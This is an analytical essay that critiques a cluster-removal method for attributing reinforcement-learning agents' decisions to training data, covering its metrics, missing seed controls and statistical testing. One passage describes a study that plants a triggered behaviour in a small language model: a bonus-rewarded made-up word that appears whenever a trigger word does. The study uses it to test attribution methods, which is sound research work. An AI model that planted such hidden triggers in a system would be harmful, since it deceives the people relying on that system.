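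The opposite problem arises in Seaquest, where the agent chooses an action many times a second and many choices are interchangeable. Moving left and moving left while firing count as different actions even if there is nothing to shoot at. This may partly explain why all the contrasts there are around 0.9. Deshmukh and colleagues describe high contrast as desirable, but a measure that is equally high for every cluster does little to help choose between them. Some of the contrast will also come from the randomness of training, and only control runs can separate that out.

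Counting changed actions also ignores how strongly a policy prefers an action. Soft actor-critic learns a probability for each action, but Deshmukh and colleagues assume the policies are deterministic when comparing them. If the original policy gives left a 51% probability and right 49%, a retrained policy that reverses these percentages counts as choosing a different action. One that gives left 99% and right 1% counts as choosing the same action, although the probabilities have changed much more. Comparing the probabilities themselves would avoid this problem.

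With continuous actions, the size of the change does count, but the published numbers are hard to interpret because it is unclear from the formula whether the squared differences across HalfCheetah's six joints are summed or averaged. The policy trained without cluster 7 has a contrast of 0.549. If this is a sum, the typical difference is about 0.3 per joint, on a scale from −1 to 1. If it is an average, the typical difference is 0.74 per joint, and the policy would run very differently.

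### Action-value difference

Some changes of action matter much more than others, and the action-value difference tries to take this into account. It compares the original action with the new one using the original policy's own action values:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|Q_{\pi_{\text{orig}}}(s, \pi_{\text{orig}}(s)) - Q_{\pi_{\text{orig}}}(s, \pi_j(s))|\,\big]$$

These values assume that the explanation policy chooses only one action and the original policy chooses the rest. On the small grid introduced earlier, going right at A is worth 0.9 and going up into the wall is worth 0.8, so an explanation policy that goes up has an action-value difference of only 0.1 at A. But if that policy chose every action, it would keep going up into the wall and never reach the goal.

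In Seaquest, leaving out cluster 3 gives an action-value difference of 1.94, not much more than the 1.55 to 1.64 for the other clusters. But the initial state value, which assumes that the retrained policy keeps control, falls from 86.0 to 3.0. Leaving out any other cluster doesn't lower it below 50. Many small losses could add up to a drop this large, though a badly trained critic could also cause it.

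The two measures disagree in another way in one grid case. The policy trained without cluster 5 changes the action on about two squares, and the differences over all 49 squares add up to 0.0393 × 49, or about 1.9. That is also the difference between heading for the goal from A and stepping into the lava. Yet the policy's initial state value is almost unchanged, at 0.3057. Perhaps none of the recorded starts leads to those squares, or the retrained agent never learned about a danger there and its value estimate leaves it out.

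Using the original policy's critic to compare actions is also a problem. The original policy chooses actions to which its own critic assigns high values, so almost any departure will look like a loss, even one that would be an improvement. In HalfCheetah, the policy trained without cluster 5 has the highest initial state value of all, 5.5% above the original. According to the original's critic, this policy's actions differ in value from the original's by 0.64 on average, the fourth-largest difference of the ten. Because the formula takes the absolute value, the average doesn't show whether those differences are gains or losses. Running both policies would be the obvious way to find out which is better.

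Deshmukh and colleagues report that the action-value difference and the action contrast are "highly correlated" in Seaquest and HalfCheetah, and they take this as support for the method. The correlation is about 0.99 in HalfCheetah but only about 0.45 in Seaquest, where removing cluster 3 alone changes it to −0.58.

Even the HalfCheetah result is weaker evidence than it looks. If the action value is smooth and peaks at the original action, a small change in action lowers the value roughly in proportion to the squared distance. The action contrast is also a squared distance, so it would rise with the loss in value whatever caused the change. Adding random errors of different sizes to the original policy's torques should produce much the same pattern. The correlation makes it likely that the critic is reasonably smooth, but it doesn't show that the missing data contained anything important.

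### Distance between data embeddings

The data distance is meant to identify the smallest change to the data among those that change the action most. An example with three features shows why it may fail. For simplicity, the embeddings are already summed and divided by M, and the softmax has a temperature of 1. The full data give (1.0, 0.5, 0), of which a small cluster contributes (0.2, 0, 0) and a large one contributes (0.4, 0.4, 0.4).

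| Data | Before softmax | After softmax | Distance from full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | (1.0, 0.5, 0) | (0.506, 0.307, 0.186) | |
| Without the small cluster | (0.8, 0.5, 0) | (0.457, 0.338, 0.205) | 0.069 |
| Without the large cluster | (0.6, 0.1, −0.4) | (0.506, 0.307, 0.186) | 0 |

Removing the large cluster subtracts the same amount from all three features. Softmax depends only on the differences between features, so the weights don't change. If removing either cluster changed the action, the rule would attribute the decision to the large one, because removing it appears not to change the data.

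Real clusters won't contribute equally to every feature, but any part of the contribution common to all features will vanish in this way. The size of the effect depends on the encoder. Many transformers rescale their output so that the entries of each vector average roughly zero, which leaves only a small common part.

The other difficulty is that the Wasserstein distance depends on the order of the features. Removing the small cluster takes 0.050 of the weight away from feature 1. Of this, 0.031 goes to feature 2, one place along, and 0.019 goes to feature 3, two places along. The distance is 0.031 × 1 + 0.019 × 2 = 0.069. If features 2 and 3 are swapped, the larger portion moves two places and the smaller portion one, so the distance becomes 0.031 × 2 + 0.019 × 1 = 0.081.

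The features of an embedding have no natural order. Feature 2 is no closer in meaning to feature 1 than feature 200 is, so renumbering the features could change which cluster is chosen even though the data stays the same. For quantities with a natural order, such as age groups, it makes sense to count moving weight further as a larger difference.

The temperature can also change which cluster wins. Suppose a third cluster contributes (0, 0, −0.3), which is possible because embeddings can have negative entries. At a temperature of 1, removing it gives a distance of 0.081, compared with 0.069 for the small cluster. At a temperature of 0.1, softmax puts nearly all the weight on the largest feature, so changing the smallest feature has little effect. The distances become 0.002 for the third cluster and 0.041 for the small one, which reverses the order. Dividing by M has the same effect as raising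 the temperature, so only the product of the two matters. Deshmukh and colleagues give no value for either.

Better measures are easy to find. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the weights is 0.050 for the small cluster in either order, though it would still be zero for the large one. The straight-line distance between the embeddings before softmax is 0.20 for the small cluster and 0.69 for the large one, which at least ranks the two clusters correctly. If the aim is to find the smallest set of trajectories, one could count them.

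The published distances also can't be compared between experiments, because Deshmukh and colleagues scaled them so that the largest in each is 1. On the grid, one cluster has a distance of 1, the next has 0.17, and the other eight have less than 0.02. The scaling doesn't affect the attributions, since the rule uses only the order of the distances.

### What the attribution shares show

Deshmukh and colleagues interpret the share of decisions attributed to each cluster as a picture of how much the agent depends on different behaviours. They don't report how many decisions they tested, but the shares contain a clue. The Seaquest shares are all multiples of 1/124, which suggests 124 decisions. The same calculation suggests 280 for HalfCheetah, 42 for Breakout and only 8 for the grid. (These are the smallest numbers that fit, and multiples of them would fit too.)

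If the grid results come from eight decisions, the 50% for cluster 6 means four decisions, and a share of zero may be due to chance. Deshmukh and colleagues write that clusters about reaching goals and avoiding lava had the most effect on the grid policy, but the cluster they label "falling into lava" received no attributions. One of their examples attributes a decision to a trajectory that ends in lava, so some of the falls must be in another cluster.

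In Seaquest, cluster 5 was chosen for only 39 of the 124 decisions, although it should have been chosen for about 115 if any two different actions counted as equally far apart. Deshmukh and colleagues say only that they assume "a metric over the action space", and Feng and colleagues report that the code Deshmukh and colleagues provided covers the grid but not Seaquest.

They may have subtracted the software's ID numbers for the actions. In the standard Atari numbering, right is 3, left is 4, and left with fire is 12. Left would then be much closer to right than to left with fire, which makes no sense as a description of the game. But subtracting these numbers would explain why so few explanation policies tie for the largest distance.

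Whichever distance was used, the shares follow the data distance closely. To see how closely, suppose that for every decision each cluster became a candidate purely by chance, with 30% probability, and that the candidate with the smallest data distance was then selected. Only the 30% in this calculation is chosen to fit.

| Seaquest cluster | Data distance | Action contrast | Decisions attributed to it | Expected from chance and data distance |
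|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.925 | 39 | 39 |
| 7 | 0.31 | 0.925 | 32 | 28 |
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.925 | 14 | 19 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.899 | 12 | 14 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.924 | 12 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.940 | 4 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.898 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.923 | 5 | 3 |

The last column comes close to the published result without using any information about what the policies do. Individual attributions may still be correct, but the overall shares can't be evidence that some behaviours influence the agent more than others, since the same shares would arise if all eight clusters influenced it equally.

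Cluster 3, for example, matters most by all three policy measures. Leaving it out gives the lowest initial state value, the largest action-value difference and the highest action contrast. Yet it receives the fewest attributions of any cluster, because its data distance is large.

Breakout has the same pattern. Deshmukh and colleagues single out two clusters, "depletion of a life" and "corner shot from the right", as the most important behaviours for learning. Together they receive 57% of the attributions, and they have the smallest data distances. Leaving out "depletion of a life" changes the agent's action in 67% of states, compared with 72 to 76% for the other ten clusters. This experiment doesn't show that losing a life teaches an agent something important, though that is plausible.

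Clifford and colleagues summarise the method as giving importance to the clusters that cause the largest policy divergence. This fairly describes the first step of the rule, but it is wrong about the results for Seaquest and Breakout, which the tie-break mostly determines.

It fits HalfCheetah better, where ties are very unlikely and the largest change in torques should decide the attribution. Leaving out cluster 9, which contains long forward strides, changes the torques most and lowers the initial state value most. The cluster also receives the second-largest share of attributions. The measures agree with each other, and the result makes sense for a robot rewarded for running forwards, so this is the most convincing of the published results.

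The largest share of HalfCheetah decisions, 20%, goes to cluster 7, even though it has the second-lowest action contrast. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a policy can be close to the original on average and still be far from it in a few states. For example, a policy whose squared difference from the original is 0.1 in four states and 2.5 in a fifth has an average of 0.58. A policy with a squared difference of 1.3 in every state has a much higher average, but the first policy is further from the original in the fifth state, so that decision goes to its cluster. Cluster 7 could likewise matter a great deal in a fifth of states and very little in the rest. The averages can't show whether it does, but a chart of the differences in each state would.

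### Seaquest with a second algorithm

If the attributions reflect the data, they should not depend too much on the learning algorithm. To test this, Deshmukh and colleagues repeated the Seaquest experiment with BCQ in place of soft actor-critic. The attribution shares from the two algorithms had a correlation of about 0.97, and they conclude that the method is reliable enough to give consistent insights across algorithms.

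The published action contrasts for the two algorithms are identical to four decimal places for all eight clusters. The two experiments used different original policies and different explanation policies, trained by different methods, so there is practically no chance that all the values would match. Most likely someone copied the column from one table into the other by mistake. The true contrasts for one of the algorithms are therefore unknown.

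The data distances are also identical, as expected, because they depend on the trajectories and the encoder, neither of which changed. This also explains why the shares are so similar. If the data distance largely determines the shares, as the calculation above suggests, two experiments with the same data distances will produce similar shares even if their algorithms depend on the data in completely different ways.

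The two algorithms' results don't agree in the remaining columns, which do depend on the trained policies. Across the eight clusters, the correlation between the algorithms is 0.07 for the initial state value and −0.04 for the action-value difference. Leaving out cluster 3 reduces the initial state value to nearly zero with soft actor-critic but lowers it by only 19% with BCQ. The largest drop with BCQ is 57%, from leaving out cluster 1. This doesn't prove that the algorithms rely on different data, because eight clusters are few and noisy critics could hide a real similarity. A fairer test would use the same states for both algorithms and ignore data distance. It would list every cluster whose removal changes the action in each state, then count how often the two algorithms' lists agree.

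## Separating the effect of the data from the randomness of training

When a policy retrained without a cluster acts differently from the original, the method attributes the difference to the missing cluster. This assumes that a second policy trained on the full data would have acted like the first. Training that second policy would test the assumption, but Deshmukh and colleagues report no such control run. If two policies trained on the same data disagree in 20% of states, an action contrast of 20% after removing a cluster is not evidence that the cluster had an effect.

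### Why a shared seed is not enough

Training a neural network involves many random choices. The program draws the initial weights at random and shuffles the data into small batches, adjusting the weights after each one. Its random numbers come from a generator that starts from a number called the seed, so runs with the same seed, code and data make the same choices.

This no longer works once the dataset changes. Suppose the program picks a recorded step by multiplying a random number between 0 and 1 by the size of the dataset. The number 0.7 picks step 700 out of 1,000. If we delete 100 steps, the same number picks step 630 of the remaining 900, which will usually be a different experience. So every batch changes, starting with the first, including batches that contained nothing from the missing cluster.

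One way round this is to keep the dataset at its full length and give the removed items a weight of zero. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, did this when they retrained image classifiers, each time leaving out one training image. The batches then match, apart from the removed items. But the first batch that should have contained a removed item still produces a slightly different update, and a slight difference can change the rest of training. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained pairs of image classifiers with the same initial weights and the same batches, but made a small change to one copy early in training. Altering a single weight was enough to make the two networks diverge, and the differences went beyond a reordering of neurons. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with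 respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes a similar experiment, which multiplied one weight by 1.001. After 128 passes through the data, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of their predictions, compared with 5.19% for networks trained from different seeds.

Strictly speaking, the missing data caused the difference between two such runs, since everything else was equal. But almost any other change, such as deleting a different trajectory or nudging one weight, would have caused a difference too, so the difference alone doesn't show what the agent learned from its falls into the lava. A developer who wants to know that needs to test whether removing the falls changes the action in a way that other changes of the same size do not.

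Kwok and colleagues found that networks become much more stable as training goes on. Starting every explanation policy from a partly trained copy of the original would therefore reduce the noise, but the copy would already have learned from the data that is supposed to be missing.

Two runs with the same seed and the same data can still produce different results because of the hardware. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may combine the parts in a different order each time, which *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) describes as a well-documented problem. The differences are tiny at first but can grow over a long training run. In *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026), agents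 learned to manage an investment portfolio. Repeated runs with one seed on one device gave excess returns between −83% and +307%, a range 70% as wide as the one across 100 different seeds.

Software settings can force a fixed order of arithmetic, at some cost in speed. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this makes training repeatable on a given platform and software version, though generally not across different types of processor. *GzDRL* (2026) has an example from a simulated hovering task, in which five runs with the same seed coincided and five runs with different seeds scattered widely. But exact repeatability doesn't reveal how much of a difference after removal is due to chance. A control run with the original seed would simply reproduce the original policy and suggest that there is no noise at all, so control runs need new seeds. (Policies stored as tables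 can avoid the problem, because an exact replay of the recorded updates involves no random choices.)

### Policies trained on the same data

In reinforcement learning, results also vary with when training stops. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that a single update to DoubleDQN, a standard Atari agent, changed the action with the highest estimated value in about 9% of states. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states, the median guess was 1,000. Much of this churn occurs because adjusting the network for the states in one batch also shifts its output in other states, as *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) explains.

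Schaul and colleagues found that churn continued after the agents had stopped improving, and also when they held the data fixed, as in offline learning. Most of the changes were not between equivalent actions, so equivalent actions alone are less likely to explain the high action contrasts in Seaquest.

Deshmukh and colleagues trained their Seaquest policies until performance levelled off, so training could as easily have stopped one update earlier or later. Batch-constrained Q-learning chooses actions by their estimated values, much as DoubleDQN does, so its preferred actions may change at a similar rate between updates. Soft actor-critic has a separate network for choosing actions, so its rate could be quite different. For either algorithm, one can estimate how much the policy changes by saving several late versions of it and comparing the actions they choose most often.

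Policies trained with different seeds can behave very differently even when they all perform well. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 18 simulated control tasks with ten seeds each. The standard algorithms achieved high returns, but the policies from different seeds gave very different probabilities to the same actions. On a running task much like HalfCheetah, one agent began with a small hop, another with a walk, and a third with a medium hop that turned into a larger jump. These agents gathered their own data, which probably adds to the variation. Policies trained offline on one fixed dataset may differ less, but how much less has to be measured for each dataset and algorithm.

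### How often unrelated policies would disagree

Without control runs, one can at least compare the published contrasts with what chance would produce. Suppose two policies choose action a in a share p<sub>a</sub> of states, but which states those are has nothing to do with each other. They agree on action a with probability p<sub>a</sub> × p<sub>a</sub>, so their chance disagreement is

$$1 - \sum_a p_a^2$$

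If all actions are equally common, this is 1 − 1/18 = 94.4% for Seaquest, which has 18 actions, and 1 − 1/4 = 75% for Breakout and the grid, which have four each.

| Experiment | Chance disagreement with equally common actions | Published action contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 94.4% | 90 to 94% |
| Breakout | 75% | 67 to 76% |
| Grid | 75% | 2 to 14% |

The retrained Seaquest and Breakout policies appear to agree with the original about as often as randomly chosen actions would. It would be surprising if removing one cluster out of eight or eleven caused this, since any two of the policies still share most of their data.

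However, the comparison does not prove that the differences are noise, because real policies do not use all their actions equally. If two unrelated Seaquest policies each chose the same favorite action in half of all states and spread the rest evenly over the other 17, they would disagree in only 73.5% of states on average, and a contrast of 90% would be well above chance. Disagreement can also be high because two policies prefer different actions. If an explanation policy learned nothing and always fired, while the original fires in 5% of states, they would disagree in 95% of states. In Breakout, two of the eleven contrasts are slightly above 75%, the most that two unrelated policies with equal action frequencies can reach on average. Either those policies have different preferences from the original or the sample of states happened to raise the figure.

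Alternatively, removing any cluster may really change nearly every action. One more training run on the full data would have helped a lot to show which explanation is right. If the two full-data policies had disagreed in 90% of Seaquest states, the contrasts would be almost entirely noise from training, but if they had disagreed in 20%, most of the contrast would have come from the change to the data.

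The grid policies agree with the original on at least 42 of about 49 squares, so they are clearly related to it. But some of the differences could still come from the randomness of training. On a grid, going right and then up is often exactly as good as going up and then right, and a tiny error in the estimated values decides between them. Two policies trained on the same 60 trajectories might therefore differ on several squares.

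For HalfCheetah, the chance level is the average squared difference between two unrelated torques, which is twice their variance. If torques are spread evenly between −1 and 1, it is 0.67 for each joint. The ten published contrasts run from 0.48 to 1.35. If they are averages over the six joints, they are around the chance level, and four exceed it. If they are sums, the chance level is 4 and all ten are far below it. Either reading is possible, so it isn't clear whether the HalfCheetah policies resemble the original at all.

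The lack of control runs also weakens the most convincing published result, the agreement between the measures for HalfCheetah's cluster 9. Those measures all come from one trained policy, and if its training run had gone badly by chance, they would all have moved in the same way.

### Control runs

A sound experiment trains several policies with different seeds on the full data and, for each cluster, several on the data without it. If a cluster contains 70 trajectories, the experiment also deletes 70 trajectories chosen at random from the whole dataset, retrains, and repeats this with other random choices. The full-data runs show how much policies differ by chance, and the random removals also include the effect of having less data. A difference is specific to what the cluster contains only if it is larger than the differences seen in both of these comparisons.

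For example, suppose the agent goes right in a certain state in 9 of 10 full-data runs but in only 3 of 10 runs without cluster 1. Fisher's exact test calculates how likely chance alone is to produce a split at least this uneven. The agent went right in 12 of the 20 runs. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 runs into two groups of ten, and 3,652 of them split those 12 at least this unevenly, in either direction. The p-value is therefore 3,652 / 184,756, or about 0.02.

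At the usual threshold of 0.05, this would count as a real effect. But testing ten clusters gives ten chances of a false alarm, and if the tests were independent, the probability of at least one could be as high as 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. That gives 0.005 here, which the result for cluster 1 does not meet.

| Right with full data | Right without the cluster | Two-sided p | Below 0.005? |
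|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 | no |
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.008 | no |
| 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0.002 | yes |
| 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.02 | no |
| 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.001 | yes |
| 18 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0.0002 | yes |

The first row is the design that Deshmukh and colleagues used. With one run of each kind, a changed action provides no evidence under this test. Five runs of each kind cannot pass the threshold for ten clusters, however consistent their results are.

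With single runs, the rule can also attribute a decision to a cluster that had no effect on it. Suppose that the original policy moved right in this state, that no cluster has any effect there, and that each training run has a 90% chance of producing a policy that moves right. The chance that all ten explanation policies also move right is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35%. So 65% of the time at least one of them will do something else, and the rule will wrongly attribute the decision to a cluster.

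Ten runs for the full data and for each of ten clusters make 110 training runs. Clusters differ in size, so each also needs a matching set of random removals, which brings the total to 210, compared with the original 11. Screening all the clusters with three runs each, then testing only the most promising ones with new seeds, takes fewer runs. If two clusters reach the second stage, the threshold is 0.025, and a split of 9 out of ten runs against 3 out of ten would pass. The screening runs can't count towards the final test, because they were used to choose those two clusters. *Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of Atari agents, warned of a similar danger when researchers select which random seeds to report.

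Testing a policy in many states cannot replace training many policies, because a single accident early in training may make a policy act oddly in thousands of states. *Why2Speak* (2026), for example, trained a model from three seeds with the same reward for accuracy and measured one aspect of its behaviour against controls within each run. The effect was statistically significant in every run, but it was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even its direction depended on the seed.

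Experimenters who measure returns by running the policies also have to allow for chance variation between test runs. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) separates this from the variation between training seeds by testing the same trained robot-arm policy twice. The four seeds of the ACT policy differed no more than chance would explain. SmolVLA policies did differ between seeds, mainly in whether the arm started moving at all. Comparing the actions of deterministic policies in a fixed list of states avoids the variation between test runs.

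### Reducing the noise

A cluster's effect is easier to detect when training is less noisy. Nguyen and colleagues compared sources of noise by removing one training image at a time and retraining small image classifiers many times without it. When the initial weights varied, the p-values for removing an image averaged 0.33 on a set of 150 handwritten digits and 0.69 on a set of 500 colour pictures. When the initial weights stayed the same and only the batches varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.49.

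Fixing the initial weights therefore helped a great deal in one case and much less in the other. The results then apply only to networks that start from those weights, but that may be enough to explain one particular agent. Larger models were noisier. On the digits, with fixed initial weights, the average rose from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.37 for a three-layer one and 0.79 for a transformer. Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting an attribution only if the influence is consistent across such random factors, which they found was rare for single images. The influence of whole clusters should be more consistent, because removing a cluster removes more data at once.

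Hussing and colleagues tried to make training more consistent. In many algorithms, including soft actor-critic, the policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's estimated value and α is a temperature. Suppose one run estimates the values of left and right as 1.0 and 0.9, and another as 0.9 and 1.0. If each policy takes the action with the highest value, the two always disagree. At a temperature of 0.1, the first policy goes left 73% of the time and the second 27%. At a temperature of 1, they go left 52% and 48% of the time, so the policies are nearly the same.

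They prove that if the temperature is at least the largest difference between the two runs' estimates divided by a constant κ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policies, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is at most 2κ. The other run's estimates aren't available during a single run, so their method uses the disagreement between two critics trained side by side instead. This reduced the divergence between seeds by about two orders of magnitude, and with suitable settings the returns did not fall. The strongest settings reduced one algorithm's return by about 5% and soft actor-critic's by more than 10%.

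Nobody has yet combined this with data removal, though it seems worth trying. The combination would only explain agents that were trained this way from the start. If the original agent came from ordinary training, explanation policies trained this way would differ from it because of the algorithm as well as the data.

### Attributing a distribution of policies

If training is partly random, a dataset determines only a probability for each policy that training could produce. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* proposes to define the influence of data as the change in this distribution when the data are removed. In the worked example, removing cluster 1 lowers the estimated probability of going right from 90% to 30%. This is more precise than "the decision depends on cluster 1", and it can be true even if one agent retrained without cluster 1 still goes right.

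The change in the average is only one way to compare two distributions. Suppose that every full-data run sets a robot's torque to 0, while half of the runs without a certain cluster set it to 0.5 and the other half to −0.5. The average torque is still 0, so a measure based on averages would report no influence. But the cluster is the reason the robot behaves predictably. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets of torques is 0.5, which does register the change. (Torques have a natural order, unlike the features of a data embedding, so the distance makes sense here.)

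The same thing happens in a small regression experiment in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. Removing one data point changed the average prediction most. Removing another changed the average only modestly but made the predictions of retrained models vary far more. A developer might care more about the second data point, especially if the model has to be retrained regularly. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the method also identified images whose removal would make training results more consistent, and retraining confirmed this effect.

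On this view, leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". This is a fair defence of the definition, although it doesn't reduce the computation the experiment needs.

The distribution of actions across runs also shows when the data don't explain a choice. If the original agent went right but only half of the full-data runs do, the data don't favour right over the alternatives in that state. The agent went right because of its seed, and an accurate explanation would give that as the reason instead of a cluster. If none of the runs go down into the lava, the data may still explain why the agent never does.

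### A behaviour with a known cause

Controls are most informative when the experimenter already knows the right answer. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) created such a case by planting a behaviour in a small language model. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote several replies to each prompt and learned from the differences in their rewards. Some replies earned a large bonus for containing a made-up word, QZXBT. After training, the model tended to produce that word whenever a prompt contained another made-up word, frobnitz. The known cause is the set of rollouts (recorded replies) that received the bonus. BehaviorTrace, the software released with the paper, tests whether attribution methods can find them.

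Nautiyal measured the strength of the behaviour as the share of 20 test prompts that produced the word. Retraining without the responsible rollouts lowered it by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on three seeds, while removing the same number of other rollouts at random never changed it. The work on Seaquest and HalfCheetah lacks this comparison, which supports the idea that removing data and retraining can identify a cause. However, much of the behaviour remained. On the first seed its strength was still about 0.65, because the model had seen ten examples of the two words together before reinforcement learning began.

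Three exact zeros are a little surprising given how sensitive training is to small changes. This may be because many of the randomly chosen rollouts had no effect on the model. In this algorithm, a group of replies that all earn the same reward produces no update, and the bonus was a main source of differences in reward. A stricter control would remove randomly chosen rollouts that did produce updates.

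These removals come from an earlier version of the experiment, in which the bonus was available throughout training. In the main version, where it was available only early on, three runs that differed only in their seed produced strengths of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7. The strongest and weakest differ by 0.6, which is more than any of the three removal effects. Comparing one normal run with one removal run that used a different seed could easily have given an effect of the wrong size or even the wrong sign.

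Nautiyal also tested faster methods that don't require retraining. These compare the gradient of each training step, which is the direction in which the step pushes the model's weights, with the direction that would make the planted behaviour more likely. They did no better than a control that ranked steps only by the size of their gradient. Of the rollouts the control selected, 42%, 40% and 39% were responsible for the behaviour on the three seeds, compared with 40%, 39% and 42% for the best of the methods and 9% by chance. The methods had mostly found the steps in which the model learned anything, whether or not it was the planted behaviour. Within the early period when the bonus was available, none of the methods did noticeably better than chance.

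Attempts to pick out individual replies were no more stable. After a correction for fluency, one method scored 0.62 on replies from one trained model, where 0.5 is chance. On a fresh set from the same model it scored 0.53, which is indistinguishable from chance. More promisingly, the gradient for the made-up word itself pointed in the expected direction on all three seeds, provided that Nautiyal measured the direction in the replies where the word occurred.

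### Testing the whole method on meaningless clusters

The control based on gradient size is a null test, which applies a method to a case where it should find nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on explaining AI needs many more null tests. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it tested a very large number of places without correcting for the number of tests. Similarly, saliency maps and several other kinds of explanation can look plausible even for neural networks with random weights.

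Correcting for multiple tests would have been enough to remove the apparent brain activity in the dead salmon. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes harder cases, in which an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a randomised network. Similarly, in retraining, an action contrast of 14% is clearly more than zero but may be no larger than the contrast between two policies trained on the same data.

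A null test for the cluster method would keep the number and sizes of the clusters but assign trajectories to them at random. The experimenter would then train the explanation policies and attribute decisions as usual. The rule always returns a cluster, so every decision would still be attributed to one. The examples might even look convincing, because the method displays trajectories that match the situation. A random cluster of Seaquest recordings will probably contain some in which enemies approach from the left, and these would seem to explain why the submarine turned left.

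Such a test would also provide the random removals of equal size. If removing the random clusters changed the agent's action as often as removing the real ones, there would be no reason to think the behaviours in the real clusters affected its decisions.

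## Removing experiences, removing their penalties, or collecting data anew

Controls can show that an agent acts differently when it learns without a certain group of experiences, but "without" can mean more than one thing. Suppose a simulated car accelerated in a bend, left the road and lost 100 points. An experimenter could delete the whole event from the record, or keep it and cancel only the loss of points. After either change, they could rerun the learning on the edited record or let the altered car gather new experience. Each combination answers a different question about why the car now brakes in that bend.

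### Deleting a mishap or only its penalty

Irfan and colleagues used their method, D'BEAST, to compare the first two options. Their car drives in CARLA, a driving simulator, and its hardest task is a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. Every 0.2 seconds, the car chooses one of nine combinations of steering (left, straight or right) and pedals (throttle, coast or brake). It earns 1 point for each metre of progress and 50 for reaching the goal. If it leaves the road, it loses 100 points and the run ends. It loses 1 point for a minor hazard, such as touching the edge of the lane or passing too close to an object, but the run continues.

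The car learns a table of action values by Q-learning, and the experimenters logged every update. In the version they call FULL, they reapply all the updates in the same order from the same initial table, which reproduces the trained table exactly. SKIP leaves out every update that recorded a mishap. NEUTRALIZE keeps those updates but removes their penalties, so leaving the road still ends the car's run but loses it no points.

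The difference is easiest to see in a small test problem called CliffWalking, where the agent has to walk around a cliff. It loses one point for each step and 100 for a fall, which also returns it to the start. All action values begin at zero. Stepping right from the start means falling, and the fully trained agent values that step at −109.17. SKIP leaves out the falls, so that value stays at 0, higher than the value of any route around the cliff, since every step loses a point. The agent therefore steps off the cliff repeatedly until time runs out. With NEUTRALIZE, the agent still learns that stepping right only returns it to the start, so it goes up instead.

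Removing penalties can also cause problems. In a small grid with holes that cost points but don't end the run, the fully trained agent values going up at 4.44 and going down at −1.17. NEUTRALIZE changes these values to 7.77 and 8.83, so the agent goes down and crosses a hole.

For the car, Irfan and colleagues divided training into six stages, each starting from the table that the previous stage had produced, and replayed every stage separately. They then counted how often each policy reached the goal from 40 new starting positions. (The percentages are calculated from their counts of updates.)

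| Stage | Updates with a mishap | FULL | SKIP | NEUTRALIZE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 19% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 25% | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 20% | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 32% | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 14% | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 22% | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In three of the six stages, the mishaps made practically no difference. On the loop and with the pedestrian, NEUTRALIZE did far worse than SKIP, even though it keeps more of the record. Removing only the penalty can mislead an agent more than removing the whole experience, which teaches it nothing. A car that cuts a corner and touches the lane edge also makes progress, so if the event stays in the record without its penalty, the car learns that cutting the corner is worthwhile.

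Which version is more useful depends on what a developer could change. Someone who suspects a faulty recording should delete it, while someone deciding how large a penalty to set should change only the penalty. Changing the penalty is just as easy in an offline dataset, since it only requires altering the reward column before retraining. Deshmukh and colleagues only deleted trajectories, so their grid results can't show whether the agent avoids lava because of the −1 or because falling in ends the run before it can earn the +1.

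### One road departure

Irfan and colleagues also explained single decisions by asking why the car chose action A instead of action B. At one junction, the car steers left and brakes (A), whereas the SKIP policy drives straight with the throttle on (B) and soon leaves the road. The search for a small group of responsible mishaps found only one, in training episode 435, when the car tried action B in this same state and left the road.

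| Record | Value of left + brake | Value of straight + throttle | Margin for left + brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 38.67 | 32.53 | 6.14 |
| Without the penalty for this event | | | 0.48 |
| Without the event | 40.16 | 41.65 | −1.49 |

(The values for left and brake follow from the published margins.) Deleting the event makes the car go straight, but if only its penalty is cancelled, the car still brakes, though by a small margin.

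The event lowers the value of going straight by ending the run, which removes future reward, and by adding a penalty. An ordinary update moves the estimate towards the reward plus the value of the next state, which here is probably around 40. Leaving the road moves it towards roughly 0 without the penalty and roughly −100 with it. We would therefore expect the penalty to lower the estimate about two and a half times as much as the lost future reward does. The published margins are roughly consistent with this, since the event without its penalty shifts the margin by 1.97 and the penalty shifts it by a further 5.66.

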